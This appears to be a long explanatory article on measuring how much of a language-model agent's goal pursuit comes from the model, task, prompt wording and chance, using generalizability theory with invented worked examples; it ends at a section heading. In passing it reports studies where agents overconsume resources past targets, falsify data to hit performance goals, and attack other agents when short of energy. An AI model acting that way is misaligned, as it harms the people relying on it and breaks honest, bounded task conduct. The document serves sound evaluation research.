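# How much of a language-model agent's goal pursuit comes from the model, the task, the wording and chance

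## What does it mean to ask how much of an agent's behaviour comes from the model?

A language-model agent is a large language model that receives a goal and works towards it in a loop, taking an action, reading the result and acting again. Researchers test how far such agents go in pursuing their goals, which is called goal-pursuit intensity, because an agent that pushes too hard may use up resources or break rules, and one that gives up early leaves the work undone. People often turn the test results into statements about the model itself, such as "this model tends to maximize". Such a statement is a trait claim, which implies that the behaviour belongs to the model and would recur in other tasks, under other wordings and on other runs. A single result cannot support a trait claim, because the task, the wording and chance also affect the result.

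### One overshoot, four explanations

A language-model agent can keep consuming a resource well past the target it was given. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku in simple simulations lasting 100 steps. In one task, the model had to hold two internal levels near a target of 100 by choosing how much of two resources to consume, while random fluctuations pushed the levels up and down. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to the target for the first few steps, then began to overconsume the second resource. From step 31 it raised the amount at almost every step, and it finished 10,978 units above the target. Both models are old by now, so the trial illustrates the question of how much of such behaviour comes from the model, but doesn't describe current systems.

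Pihlakas and Kuriakose saw the accelerating pattern in GPT-4o mini but not in the other model they tested, Claude 3.5 Haiku, so GPT-4o mini may tend to maximize. But in another of their tasks, where heavy harvesting slows regrowth, GPT-4o mini took less than it could have, while Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested greedily.

The task may be responsible instead. When the simulation had one level to regulate rather than two, both models mostly kept it near the target, so the failures depended on having a second objective.

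Or the behaviour may come from the wording. The system prompt included an instruction to "optimise for the best rewards" and left the model to infer that overshooting was penalised. The study did not include other wordings of that prompt, but in a related task, with diminishing returns on two resources, adding a sentence that recommended balance improved performance without eliminating the failures.

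Chance also affects behaviour. A run is one execution of a model on a task and prompt, and runs with the same model, task and prompt differ because the model samples its output at random and the computing system adds some randomness. Two other trials of GPT-4o mini on the same task ended 227 and 131 units above the target, a small fraction of 10,978. The simulation's fluctuations also differed between trials, so some of the randomness came from the environment as well as from the model. Pihlakas and Kuriakose chose these trials to illustrate failures, and their data files also include trials with no obvious runaway behaviour.

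### Three ways to score goal pursuit

The simplest score is the amount an agent takes beyond a stated target. It is zero if the agent stops at the target and negative if it stops short, which also happens. In *Push Your Agent*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a set number of distinct valid items in a code repository, and an external checker kept count. Two commercial coding agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI running gpt-5.4, solved many of the tasks that required 50 items. At 100 items, they succeeded in three of nine runs per condition.

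Another score is how often an agent breaks a constraint to succeed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) has 40 scenarios, nearly half of them in healthcare and clinical trials. The agent is under pressure to reach a performance target, which it can do by falsifying data, for example.

Effort can also serve as the score, provided it is set against ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their formula is:

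goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choice) ÷ (result with full use of ability − result of random choice)

In one of Everitt and colleagues' tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks as often as it likes, but each measurement is imprecise. As an invented example, if random choice gives a tower of 15 cm, full use of the model's measuring skill would give 17 cm, and the model builds 16.5 cm, then it scores 0.75, because it gained 1.5 of the possible 2 cm over random choice. To estimate the full-use figure, they tested measurement as a separate task and then simulated the towers the model would have built if it had measured equally well in the tower task. In a longer tower-building task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and went ahead without them.

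These scores can disagree. An agent that builds the best tower its skill allows scores 1 for goal-directedness, even though it has neither overshot a target nor broken a rule. The goal-directedness formula always counts a higher result as better, so it measures effort but not excess. Claims about a trait should therefore specify the score they are based on.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

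*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a system's capabilities, which are what it can do, from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. Goal-pursuit intensity is a propensity. In a test, more capability helps, or at least does no harm, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that too much or too little of a propensity can spoil the result. It gives the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so the reckless agent and the overcautious one both choose badly.

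Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also warn that existing tests often mix the two up when their situations vary in difficulty. The agents that stopped short of their item counts could easily be misread this way. Much of their shortfall came from losing track of completed work, which is a limit of ability, although stopping at 60 items out of 100 looks like a lack of persistence. Cai and colleagues found that merely blocking the agent from finishing early did not make large targets reliable, but success rose to between 69% and 78% when the control software also recorded which items the agent had submitted and which search pages it had seen. Without that help, the same model, gpt-5.4, succeeded on 30.6% of tasks in one software framework and 16.7% in another. A study of the model itself has to hold such software fixed or vary it on purpose.

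The overshoot in *BioBlue* is harder to classify. The models usually began well. Pihlakas and Kuriakose take this as a sign that the models understood the task, but still list limited capability among the possible causes.

### Maximizing and satisficing

A maximizer keeps seeking more, or better, for as long as more is available, while a satisficer stops at good enough. The contrast goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* questioned the picture of an "economic man" who always works out how to reach the highest attainable point on his scale of preferences. A satisficer has an aspiration level, a threshold that separates acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), a satisficer's behaviour changes when it reaches the acceptable range, whereas a maximizer's choices don't depend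 on a target being unmet. This suggests a rough test: an agent that maximizes the number of units continues past 100 just as it continued past 99, while a satisficer with a threshold of 100 stops there. The test is not conclusive, because a maximizer whose reward peaks at 100 units also stops there. It is therefore safest to use both words to describe behaviour under a stated objective.

How a test result can be used depends on whether such a tendency is stable. If overshooting comes from the model, a developer can expect it in untested deployments, and choosing or training a different model is a sensible remedy. If it comes from one phrase in the prompt, changing the phrase is easier and changing the model may achieve nothing. If it depends on pursuing two objectives at once, the result is a reason to avoid that kind of task. If it appears in only some runs, one clean run is poor reassurance.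 The tendency matters for safety because, as Everitt and colleagues note, excessive goal-directedness is a precondition for an AI system to use unsafe or unethical means towards a longer-term goal, for instance by acquiring resources or deceiving people.

### Splitting the variation in a grid

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the standard measure of how much a set of numbers differ. As an example, suppose two models are each given the same task under two different prompts, and each run is scored by the number of units it collects beyond the target. Each combination of model, task and prompt is a cell. A cell usually contains several runs, and the numbers below are invented cell averages.

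In the first grid the prompt makes no difference and the model makes all of it:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 40 |
| Model B | 10 | 10 |

Here "model A overshoots more than model B" is a fair description, at least for these two prompts. Now let the prompt do all the work:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 40 | 10 |

A researcher who tested only model A with prompt 1 would see the same 40 as before and might report the same tendency, even though it would come from the prompt.

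In the last grid the models swap places:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 10 |
| Model B | 10 | 40 |

Each model averages 25, and so does each prompt. Neither has any effect on average, but the scores vary as much as in the other two grids. This is an interaction, meaning variation that arises because the effect of one source depends on another. All three grids contain two 40s and two 10s, so each has a mean of 25 and a variance of 225, and only the arrangement of the scores shows where the variation comes from. The swap makes it hard to attribute a trait to either model, because changing the prompt reverses which one pushes harder.

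Model and prompt interact when the prompt's effect depends on the model, even if the models' ranking stays the same. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) reports trials in which two agents ran short of energy and could attack or share. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials under the default prompt and in 16.7% when the prompt presented the situation as a game. The other four models never attacked under either prompt, so the change of prompt affected the attack rate only for GPT-4o. Its percentages equal five-sixths and one-sixth, which suggests very few trials per combination of model and prompt, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight. A single run per combination could not distinguish an interaction from luck.

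### Rewording and reframing

Two kinds of prompt change need separate treatment, although the grids treat every change alike. A rewording, such as a paraphrase or a new layout, keeps the prompt's meaning. A reframing changes what the agent learns about its goal, permissions, stakes or role. For example, the prompt "Collect exactly 100 units of ore, then stop." could be reworded as "Your job is to gather 100 units of ore, no more and no fewer, and then finish." It could be reframed as "Collect at least 100 units of ore. Every extra unit earns a bonus."

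An agent that stops at 100 under the original prompt and collects 300 under the bonus prompt has done what each prompt asked. If it stops at 100 under the original prompt but collects 300 under the paraphrase, its behaviour is unstable, because both prompts ask for the same thing. A study that pools these two kinds of prompt change will make a model that follows instructions look unstable.

Paraphrases and reframings can be hard to tell apart. "Make sure we have 100 units" looks like a paraphrase of "collect 100 units", but it arguably permits a surplus. The balancing hint in *BioBlue* is also borderline. It spelled out a consequence of the diminishing returns that the prompt had already described, but it also recommended a course of action, which makes it closer to a reframing.

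Benchmarks often reframe tasks deliberately. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* has two versions of its prompts. The mandated version demands an outcome, for example "We must ensure that the analysis shows statistical significance". The incentivized version attaches high stakes to a performance figure without ordering the agent to reach it. The paper treats failure under the mandate as obedience and failure under the incentive as proactive deception. A model that falsifies data only under the mandate is responding to a changed instruction, so its behaviour is consistent but still not acceptable.

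Models can differ in how strongly they respond to a reframing. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) studied when tool-using agents stop searching. Of the models tested, only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed a stopping rule stated in words, and only in part. They scored 0.09 and 0.08 on a measure of how far stopping tracked the evidence, compared with 0.37 and 0.33 when software enforced the rule. The instruction had little or no effect on the other models, so this is again an interaction between model and wording.

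### Where the tools come from

The statistics come from educational testing, where a pupil's mark depends on the questions, the format and the person marking as well as on the pupil. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, applies the method to AI by treating the model as the pupil. It splits the variance of benchmark scores into parts for the model, the test item, the interaction between the two and a remainder. Generalizability theory extends this split to several testing conditions at once. Running one task under many prompts comes from benchmark research, where changing the prompt format alone can change how models rank. Stanford AIMS Lab compares this to the effect of test format in schools, where the same knowledge earns different marks in different formats.

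## How does generalizability theory split the variation?

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for working out how much of the variation in a set of scores comes from the people or systems being tested and how much from the testing conditions. Shavelson and Webb trace it to a 1963 journal article in *Generalizability Theory*. Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues gave it its standard form in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and most researchers date the theory from that book, according to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability Theory References* (2020).

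In a generalizability study, a researcher tests several objects under several conditions and estimates how much of the total variance each source contributes. These amounts are called variance components. In a decision study, the researcher then uses them to project how reliable a score would be with different numbers of tasks, prompts or runs.

### Classical test theory and its single error term

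In classical test theory, the older approach, an observed score is the sum of a true score and a single error term. A researcher can estimate how large the error is but can't tell whether it comes from the questions, the markers or the day of the test.

Brennan's teaching module *Generalizability Theory* illustrates the difference with an invented writing test. Each person writes essays on three prompts, two raters mark every essay, and the reliability is 0.74. If the number of prompts doubles to six, the classical Spearman–Brown formula for a doubled test, 2 × reliability ÷ (1 + reliability), predicts a reliability of 0.85. Calculating with separate error terms gives 0.82. The classical figure is higher because the formula halves all of the error, including the part that comes from raters ranking people differently. Extra prompts don't reduce that part if the same two raters mark all the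 essays.

The gap in Brennan's example is small because raters contribute little of the error. It grows when a researcher adds more of a condition that contributes little error but no more of one that contributes a lot. This can easily happen with language-model agents, because repeating a run is much easier than writing a new task.

Classical theory also relies on parallel forms, which are versions of a test with equal average scores. Generalizability theory requires only randomly parallel forms, according to *An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a set of training slides from the National Council on Measurement in Education. Each form is a random draw of conditions, so one may be harder than another. This suits agent tests, since two sets of tasks rarely lead agents to overshoot by exactly the same amount.

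### Objects, facets and universes

The object of measurement is what a score should describe. In a study of goal pursuit, this is the model, but researchers can choose a different object. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) uses a model's profile across a range of outcomes, so its reliability figures apply to the shape of that profile, not the model's overall level.

A facet is a set of similar conditions of measurement. A study of agents might have task, prompt and run as its facets. Each task is one condition of the task facet, and each wording is one condition of the prompt facet.

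A universe is the full set of conditions that the researcher would accept. Brennan distinguishes two universes. The researcher draws conditions for the first study from the universe of admissible observations, and the conclusions should extend to the universe of generalization. The researcher has to define both. One researcher might accept any task in which an agent gathers a resource, and another might accept only tasks in code repositories. Their results could differ without either being wrong, so researchers have to report which universe they used.

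An object's universe score is its average over the whole universe, and it replaces the true score of classical test theory. For a model, this is the average score it would get over every acceptable task, wording and run, and a claim that the model has some trait is a claim about this average.

The choice of universe also determines how to treat reframings. If the prompt facet includes both rewordings and reframings, the prompt components combine their effects, so a researcher who wants to study both can make reframing a separate facet.

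A facet is random if its conditions stand in for many others that the researcher might have used, and fixed if the researcher would use the same ones again. Ten tasks form a random facet if they represent agent work in general, but a fixed facet if the conclusion is only about those ten. Calling tasks random is an assumption, because benchmark authors write or collect tasks that interest them and rarely sample them at random from a defined population. The calculation therefore can't show whether the result extends to kinds of task they never considered.

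Facets can be crossed or nested. Tasks and models are crossed when every model attempts every task. Prompts are nested in tasks when each task has its own set of wordings. Runs are always nested in cells, because the third run of one model has no connection to the third run of another. The first stage should usually cross every facet except runs, because researchers can then use the variance components to project both crossed and nested designs. They can't project a crossed design from a nested one, because nesting merges some components permanently.

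### The equation for one score

Take a design in which every model attempts every task under every prompt, with several runs in each cell. The score of model m on task t with prompt p in run r is then:

X(m,t,p,r) = μ + ν(m) + ν(t) + ν(p) + ν(mt) + ν(mp) + ν(tp) + ν(mtp) + ε(r)

Here μ is the mean over all models and conditions, each ν is an effect that raises or lowers the score, and ε is the difference between one run and the average of its cell. Brennan's equation for the writing test has the same form, with people, prompts and raters as its three sources, but the test has only one score per cell, so the equation combines the three-way interaction and the leftover error in one term. Repeated runs let us separate them.

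The effects are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of a single score. The values below are invented for a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of an available surplus that an agent takes after reaching its target.

| Source | What the term captures | Invented component |
|---|---|---|
| Model, m | Some models take more than others on average, over all tasks and prompts | 0.020 |
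| Task, t | Some tasks lead every model to take more | 0.030 |
| Prompt, p | Some wordings raise or lower every model's score on every task | 0.005 |
| Model–task, mt | A model takes unusually much or little on particular tasks | 0.020 |
| Model–prompt, mp | A wording affects one model more than another, whatever the task | 0.010 |
| Task–prompt, tp | A wording matters more on some tasks, for all models alike | 0.005 |
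| Three-way, mtp | One model reacts to one wording on one task | 0.010 |
| Run, r | The same model, task and prompt give different scores on different runs | 0.050 |
| Total | | 0.150 |

The model share is 0.020 ÷ 0.150, or 13% of the variance of single scores. Runs contribute the most, followed by tasks.

The interaction terms are the least intuitive. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a model that has memorised a specific test question. Its success comes from the pairing of that model with that question, so it is little evidence of the model's general ability and doesn't mean the question is easy. An agent might likewise overshoot only on tasks that resemble a game in its training data, which would show up as model–task variance.

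### From mean squares to variance components

Researchers can't observe the components directly, so they have to estimate them from scores. The traditional method is analysis of variance, which starts by computing a mean square for each source of variation. For a smaller example, again with invented scores, suppose three models each attempt two tasks under one prompt, with two runs for each combination of model and task. The score is the number of units beyond the target.

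| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Model average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 42, 30 | 26, 22 | 30 |
| Model B | 24, 16 | 20, 20 | 20 |
| Model C | 22, 10 | 6, 2 | 10 |
| Task average | 24 | 16 | 20 |

To calculate a source's mean square, the researcher squares each of its deviations, multiplies each square by the number of runs that deviation covers, and adds the results. The researcher then divides the sum by the degrees of freedom, which is the number of deviations that are free to vary.

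- Models: the averages lie 10, 0 and −10 from the overall mean of 20, and each covers four runs. The sum is 4 × (100 + 0 + 100) = 800. With two degrees of freedom, the mean square is 400.
- Tasks: the averages lie 4 and −4 from the mean, and each covers six runs. The sum is 6 × (16 + 16) = 192. With one degree of freedom, the mean square is also 192.
- Model–task interaction: model A averages 36 on task 1. The overall mean, the model's effect and the task's effect predict 20 + 10 + 4 = 34, which leaves 2. The six cells leave 2, −2, −4, 4, 2 and −2. Each covers two runs, so the sum is 2 × 48 = 96, and with two degrees of freedom the mean square is 48.
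- Runs: the squared distances between the runs and their cell averages add up to 192. With six degrees of freedom, the mean square is 32.

A mean square is not yet a component, because it picks up variation from other sources too. Model A's average of 30 depends on which two tasks it faced and on how its four runs happened to turn out. Even if all models had the same universe score, their averages would differ a little for those reasons. Statistical theory gives the expected mean square, which is the average value a mean square would take if the researcher repeated the whole study many times with new models, tasks and runs. Setting each observed value equal to its expected value gives equations that the researcher can solve from the bottom up:

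| Source | Mean square | Expected mean square | Estimated component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 400 | σ²(r) + 2σ²(mt) + 4σ²(m) | (400 − 48) ÷ 4 = 88 |
| Tasks | 192 | σ²(r) + 2σ²(mt) + 6σ²(t) | (192 − 48) ÷ 6 = 24 |
| Model–task | 48 | σ²(r) + 2σ²(mt) | (48 − 32) ÷ 2 = 8 |
| Runs | 32 | σ²(r) | 32 |

The components add up to 152, so the model's share is 88 ÷ 152, or 58%. With only one run per cell, the last two rows would merge into one.

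The full design, with M models, T tasks, P prompts and R runs per cell, works in the same way but has more terms.

| Mean square | Expected value |
|---|---|
| MS(m) | σ²(r) + Rσ²(mtp) + PRσ²(mt) + TRσ²(mp) + TPRσ²(m) |
| MS(t) | σ²(r) + Rσ²(mtp) + PRσ²(mt) + MRσ²(tp) + MPRσ²(t) |
| MS(p) | σ²(r) + Rσ²(mtp) + TRσ²(mp) + MRσ²(tp) + MTRσ²(p) |
| MS(mt) | σ²(r) + Rσ²(mtp) + PRσ²(mt) |
| MS(mp) | σ²(r) + Rσ²(mtp) + TRσ²(mp) |
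| MS(tp) | σ²(r) + Rσ²(mtp) + MRσ²(tp) |
| MS(mtp) | σ²(r) + Rσ²(mtp) |
| MS(r) | σ²(r) |

For the model component, solving these equations gives:

σ²(m) = [MS(m) − MS(mt) − MS(mp) + MS(mtp)] ÷ (T × P × R)

MS(m) contains the three-way and run variance once. Subtracting both two-way mean squares removes it twice, so the formula adds it back once.

### Why an estimate can be negative

An estimated variance can be negative, even though a true variance can't, because the estimate is the difference between two uncertain numbers. The earlier grid in which two models swap places under two prompts is an extreme case. Both models average 25, so the mean square for models is 0, while the mean square for the interaction is 900. With two prompts and one score per cell, the estimated model component is (0 − 900) ÷ 2 = −450.

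The negative sign means that the models' averages, which are exactly equal in the grid, are closer than the interaction would lead one to expect. When prompts affect models this differently, even two models with the same universe score would usually have different averages, because a sample of two prompts would favour one of them.

Less extreme cases are common in small studies. If the true model–task component were zero in the design with three models, two tasks and two runs, the mean squares for the interaction and for runs would have the same expected value. If the scores also followed a normal distribution, the interaction's mean square would be the smaller one in about 58% of such studies, making the estimate of the component negative.

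NCME attributes negative estimates to sampling variability, suggests larger samples as a possible remedy, and notes that researchers often set such values to zero before a decision study. That is reasonable for a single projection, but it makes the average estimate too high, because the ordinary estimates are correct on average and only the negative ones are raised. Researchers can also fit the components by maximum likelihood or Bayesian methods, which usually agree closely with analysis of variance except when negative estimates occur.

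A positive estimate from a small study can be just as unreliable. In the worked example, the model mean square has only two degrees of freedom because there are three models. Its observed value is 400, but under the same assumption of normality, a 95% interval for its expected value would run from about 108 to about 15,800. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which applies Brennan's equations to five language models, reports a generalizability coefficient of 0.25 with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. More tasks and runs would not fully remove this uncertainty, because the model component describes how much models differ, and five models are a small sample.

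### Relative and absolute error

The components describe single scores, but researchers usually compare averages over several tasks, prompts and runs. An average varies less than a single score, so in a decision study researchers divide each component by the number of conditions averaged over. If a model attempts T tasks under P prompts, with R runs for each task–prompt pair, the model–task component is divided by T, the model–prompt component by P, and the run component by T × P × R.

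Which components count as error depends on the claim. For a ranking, such as "model A overshoots more than model B", the difficulty of a task doesn't matter as long as both models face it, because it moves both scores equally. Only variation that affects models differently can change the ranking. The result is the relative error variance:

relative error = σ²(mt)/T + σ²(mp)/P + σ²(mtp)/(T × P) + σ²(r)/(T × P × R)

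For a claim about one model's level, such as "model A takes 40% of the surplus", the task's own effect matters as well. A set of unusually tempting tasks would raise the figure for every model. The absolute error variance includes those effects:

absolute error = relative error + σ²(t)/T + σ²(p)/P + σ²(tp)/(T × P)

Each type of error has its own coefficient:

generalizability coefficient = σ²(m) ÷ [σ²(m) + relative error]

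dependability coefficient = σ²(m) ÷ [σ²(m) + absolute error]

The generalizability and dependability coefficients both lie between 0 and 1, and dependability is never higher than generalizability. The generalizability coefficient is roughly the squared correlation between the observed averages and the universe scores. If two teams tested the same large group of models, and each team used its own random draw of tasks and prompts, the correlation between their results would be close to this coefficient.

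The claim "this model tends to maximize" can be relative or absolute. If it means that the model maximizes more than other models do, the generalizability coefficient applies. If it means that the model exceeds its targets to a stated degree, the dependability coefficient is stricter and more suitable.

The names are not consistent across the literature, so a published coefficient is hard to interpret without its formula. Stanford AIMS Lab uses "generalizability coefficient" for both the ratio with relative error and the model's share of the total variance of a single score. The second quantity equals the dependability coefficient for one task, one prompt and one run, and is 13% in the invented components.

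### Spending 200 runs per model

The invented components show how much the design of a study matters. Begin with the cheapest possible study, in which each model attempts one task once under one prompt. Nothing averages out, so the relative error is:

0.020 + 0.010 + 0.010 + 0.050 = 0.090

The generalizability coefficient is 0.020 ÷ (0.020 + 0.090) = 0.18. A ranking from this study would be mostly luck.

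Now suppose the researcher can afford 200 runs per model and spends them all on the same task and prompt. Only the run component shrinks:

0.020 + 0.010 + 0.010 + 0.050/200 = 0.04025

The coefficient rises to 0.020 ÷ 0.06025 = 0.33.

Alternatively, the researcher can spread the same 200 runs over 10 tasks, 5 prompts and 4 runs per cell:

0.020/10 + 0.010/5 + 0.010/50 + 0.050/200 = 0.0020 + 0.0020 + 0.0002 + 0.00025 = 0.00445

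The coefficient is now 0.020 ÷ 0.02445 = 0.82, just above the common threshold of 0.80. For dependability, the effects of tasks and prompts join the error:

0.00445 + 0.030/10 + 0.005/5 + 0.005/50 = 0.00855

This gives 0.020 ÷ 0.02855 = 0.70. The standard error is the square root of 0.00855, or about 0.09, so even with the better design, a model that averages 0.40 would have a wide 95% range of roughly 0.22 to 0.58.

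Other ways of dividing the 200 runs fall between these results or improve on them:

| Tasks | Prompts | Runs per cell | Relative error | Generalizability | Dependability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 200 | 0.0403 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 50 | 4 | 0.0207 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 1 | 4 | 0.0109 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.0045 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.0023 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Testing a model on fifty tasks with one prompt gives less error than testing it on one task with fifty prompts, because the model–task variance component is twice the model–prompt component. Both designs still leave much more error than designs that vary tasks and prompts together, because using only one task or one prompt leaves the error from that source with nothing to average it out.

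The design in the last row has the highest coefficients, although it uses only one run per combination of task and prompt. Each additional run brings a new combination, so it averages out several sources of variation at once. A researcher who starts with this design can't separate the three-way interaction from run noise, and so can't tell how much a model varies when the task and prompt stay the same. This doesn't affect the projection, because with one run per cell both components are divided by the same number and only their sum matters.

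Different variance components would change these projections and favour other designs. If the run component were 0.500 instead of 0.050, the coefficient for 10 tasks, 5 prompts and 4 runs would drop from 0.82 to 0.75, and run noise would make up more than a third of the remaining error. Yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an agent broke a constraint, also need care because their run variance changes with how often the outcome occurs.

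The choice of design also depends on cost. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies decision studies to language models that label or grade material. In that setting, adding items, prompt variants or repeats just takes more API calls, so a researcher can trade them off within one computing budget. The paper recommends a small pilot study to estimate how much variance each source contributes. It projects the error of an overall average with the model held fixed, so its formula differs from the ones for comparing models, but it divides the variance components by the numbers of conditions in the same way. The trade-off is less even for agents, since a new run needs only computing time but a new task may need an environment, a scoring rule and someone to check both.

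The preference for more tasks has a precedent in human testing. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter concluded that it takes many tasks to reliably measure elementary mathematics and science achievement, or job performance in the military.

### Why extra runs alone fail

With one task and one prompt, 0.040 of the relative error remains no matter how many runs are added. As the number of runs grows without limit, the coefficient approaches 0.020 ÷ 0.060, or one third. The 200 runs have already brought it to 0.332, so another thousand would barely raise it. The runs do show very precisely how each model behaves on that task under that wording.

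The researcher may not notice the problem, because the data from such a study look excellent. With a single task and prompt, the model's own component can't be separated from its interactions with them. All four components appear as one difference between models:

0.020 + 0.020 + 0.010 + 0.010 = 0.060

An analysis that ignores the missing facets would then calculate a reliability of 0.060 ÷ (0.060 + 0.00025) = 0.996, but the coefficient for the universe the researcher cares about is still 0.33.

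Brennan (2017) illustrates "the problem of one" in *Using G Theory to Examine Confounded Effects* with an example in which several raters mark essays that all answer a single prompt. The variance between people then includes the interaction between people and that prompt, which he describes as almost always quite large. Because this interaction is counted in the numerator of the reliability coefficient instead of in the error, the error looks too small and the reliability too high.

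Repeating the study does not help if every repetition has the same gap. Brennan describes testing organisations that cite high correlations from many analyses, each using a different single prompt. Those correlations are all inflated in the same way, so their average is inflated too. Fixing this requires a study in which the same people answer at least two prompts. Even a smaller additional study of this kind can help separate the components approximately. For agents, this would mean giving the same models several tasks and prompts and analysing all the scores together.

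Rerunning a model on an unchanged benchmark measures test–retest reliability, to use the older term. NCME shows that this is a generalizability coefficient with the items fixed and the occasions random. It is a sensible way to check whether the same test would give the same result next week, but an agent could have perfect test–retest reliability and still behave quite differently on the next task.

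*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a pilot in which a language model scored 20 responses twice and gave exactly the same scores both times. The reliability was 1.000, but it would have been 1.000 however good or bad the judge was, so the repetition gave no information. The paper proposes varying the phrasing of the scoring instruction instead, which does give information. With only three phrasings, though, the estimate is imprecise. In 200 simulated studies, the middle 90% of dependability coefficients ranged from 0.667 to 0.988.

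### Fixed tasks and nested prompts

A researcher can raise the coefficient without collecting any data by narrowing the universe. In Brennan's writing test, the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.88 if the examiner treats the three prompts as fixed. The interaction between people and prompts then counts as part of what the test measures. In the invented agent study with 10 tasks, 5 prompts and 4 runs, fixing the tasks moves 0.020/10 from the error to the model's side:

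(0.020 + 0.002) ÷ (0.020 + 0.002 + 0.00245) = 0.90

The increase from 0.82 to 0.90 is legitimate for a claim about those ten tasks, for example when a company will use an agent for exactly those jobs, but it doesn't support a claim about a trait.

Nesting changes the result as well. Many wordings fit only one task, since a paraphrase of an ore-gathering instruction is useless for a task about clinical data. If each of the 10 tasks has its own 5 wordings, the study covers 50 wordings instead of 5, and the model–prompt component shrinks by a factor of 50:

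0.020/10 + (0.010 + 0.010)/50 + 0.050/200 = 0.00265

The coefficient is 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the crossed design. But someone has to write ten times as many wordings, and the data can no longer show whether a model reacts to a style of wording in general or only on particular tasks.

The opposite happens if each model has its own prompts, for instance because developers have tuned them. A wording that raises every score now benefits only the model that receives it, so the prompt's own effect becomes part of the relative error. With 5 separate prompts per model, each applied to all 10 tasks for 4 runs, the relative error is:

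0.020/10 + (0.005 + 0.010)/5 + (0.005 + 0.010)/50 + 0.050/200 = 0.00555

The coefficient drops to 0.78. With a single tuned prompt per model, no analysis could separate the model's effect from the prompt's, so any difference between two agents could be attributed only to the combination of model and prompt.

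## How much does an agent's score change when nothing but chance changes?

Researchers can measure the effect of chance by running the same model on the same task with the same prompt several times and comparing the results. They have done this mostly for task success. Ten identical evaluations of a coding agent on 500 tasks can give overall scores several percentage points apart, and on a single task the same agent often succeeds in one run and fails in the next.

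### Why identical inputs give different runs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities, which the software then usually uses to draw the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the draw uses pseudo-random numbers, so a run is repeatable in principle if the seed, the model, the input and the numerical environment all stay the same. Those conditions often don't hold for agents. An agent may also read web pages, databases and tool results, and a web page can change or a tool can time out even when the seed is fixed.

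At temperature 0 the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random, but identical requests can still get different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that a large Qwen3 model, sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

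The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and its software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The answer to one request can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When Thinking Machines replaced the standard routines with ones that keep the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The replacements were slower, and in a speed test with a smaller model the best version took 42 seconds instead of 26. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can accept the slower speed, but users of a commercial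 service usually have no control over the batches.

The effect does not always appear. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports running one prompt in five batch settings, always picking the highest-scoring token. The answer changed only in a batch of eight identical prompts, starting at token 58.

Rounding can also change benchmark scores. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested four models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. On the AIME'24 mathematics competition, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with a 32-bit format. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so a few changed answers change the score a lot. On the 500 questions of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation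 was 1 point. Reasoning models are more affected because they write long chains of thought, in which the top two tokens are often almost tied. In one case, the probabilities of "have" and "know" were 46.65% and 46.64%.

### From one token to a different outcome

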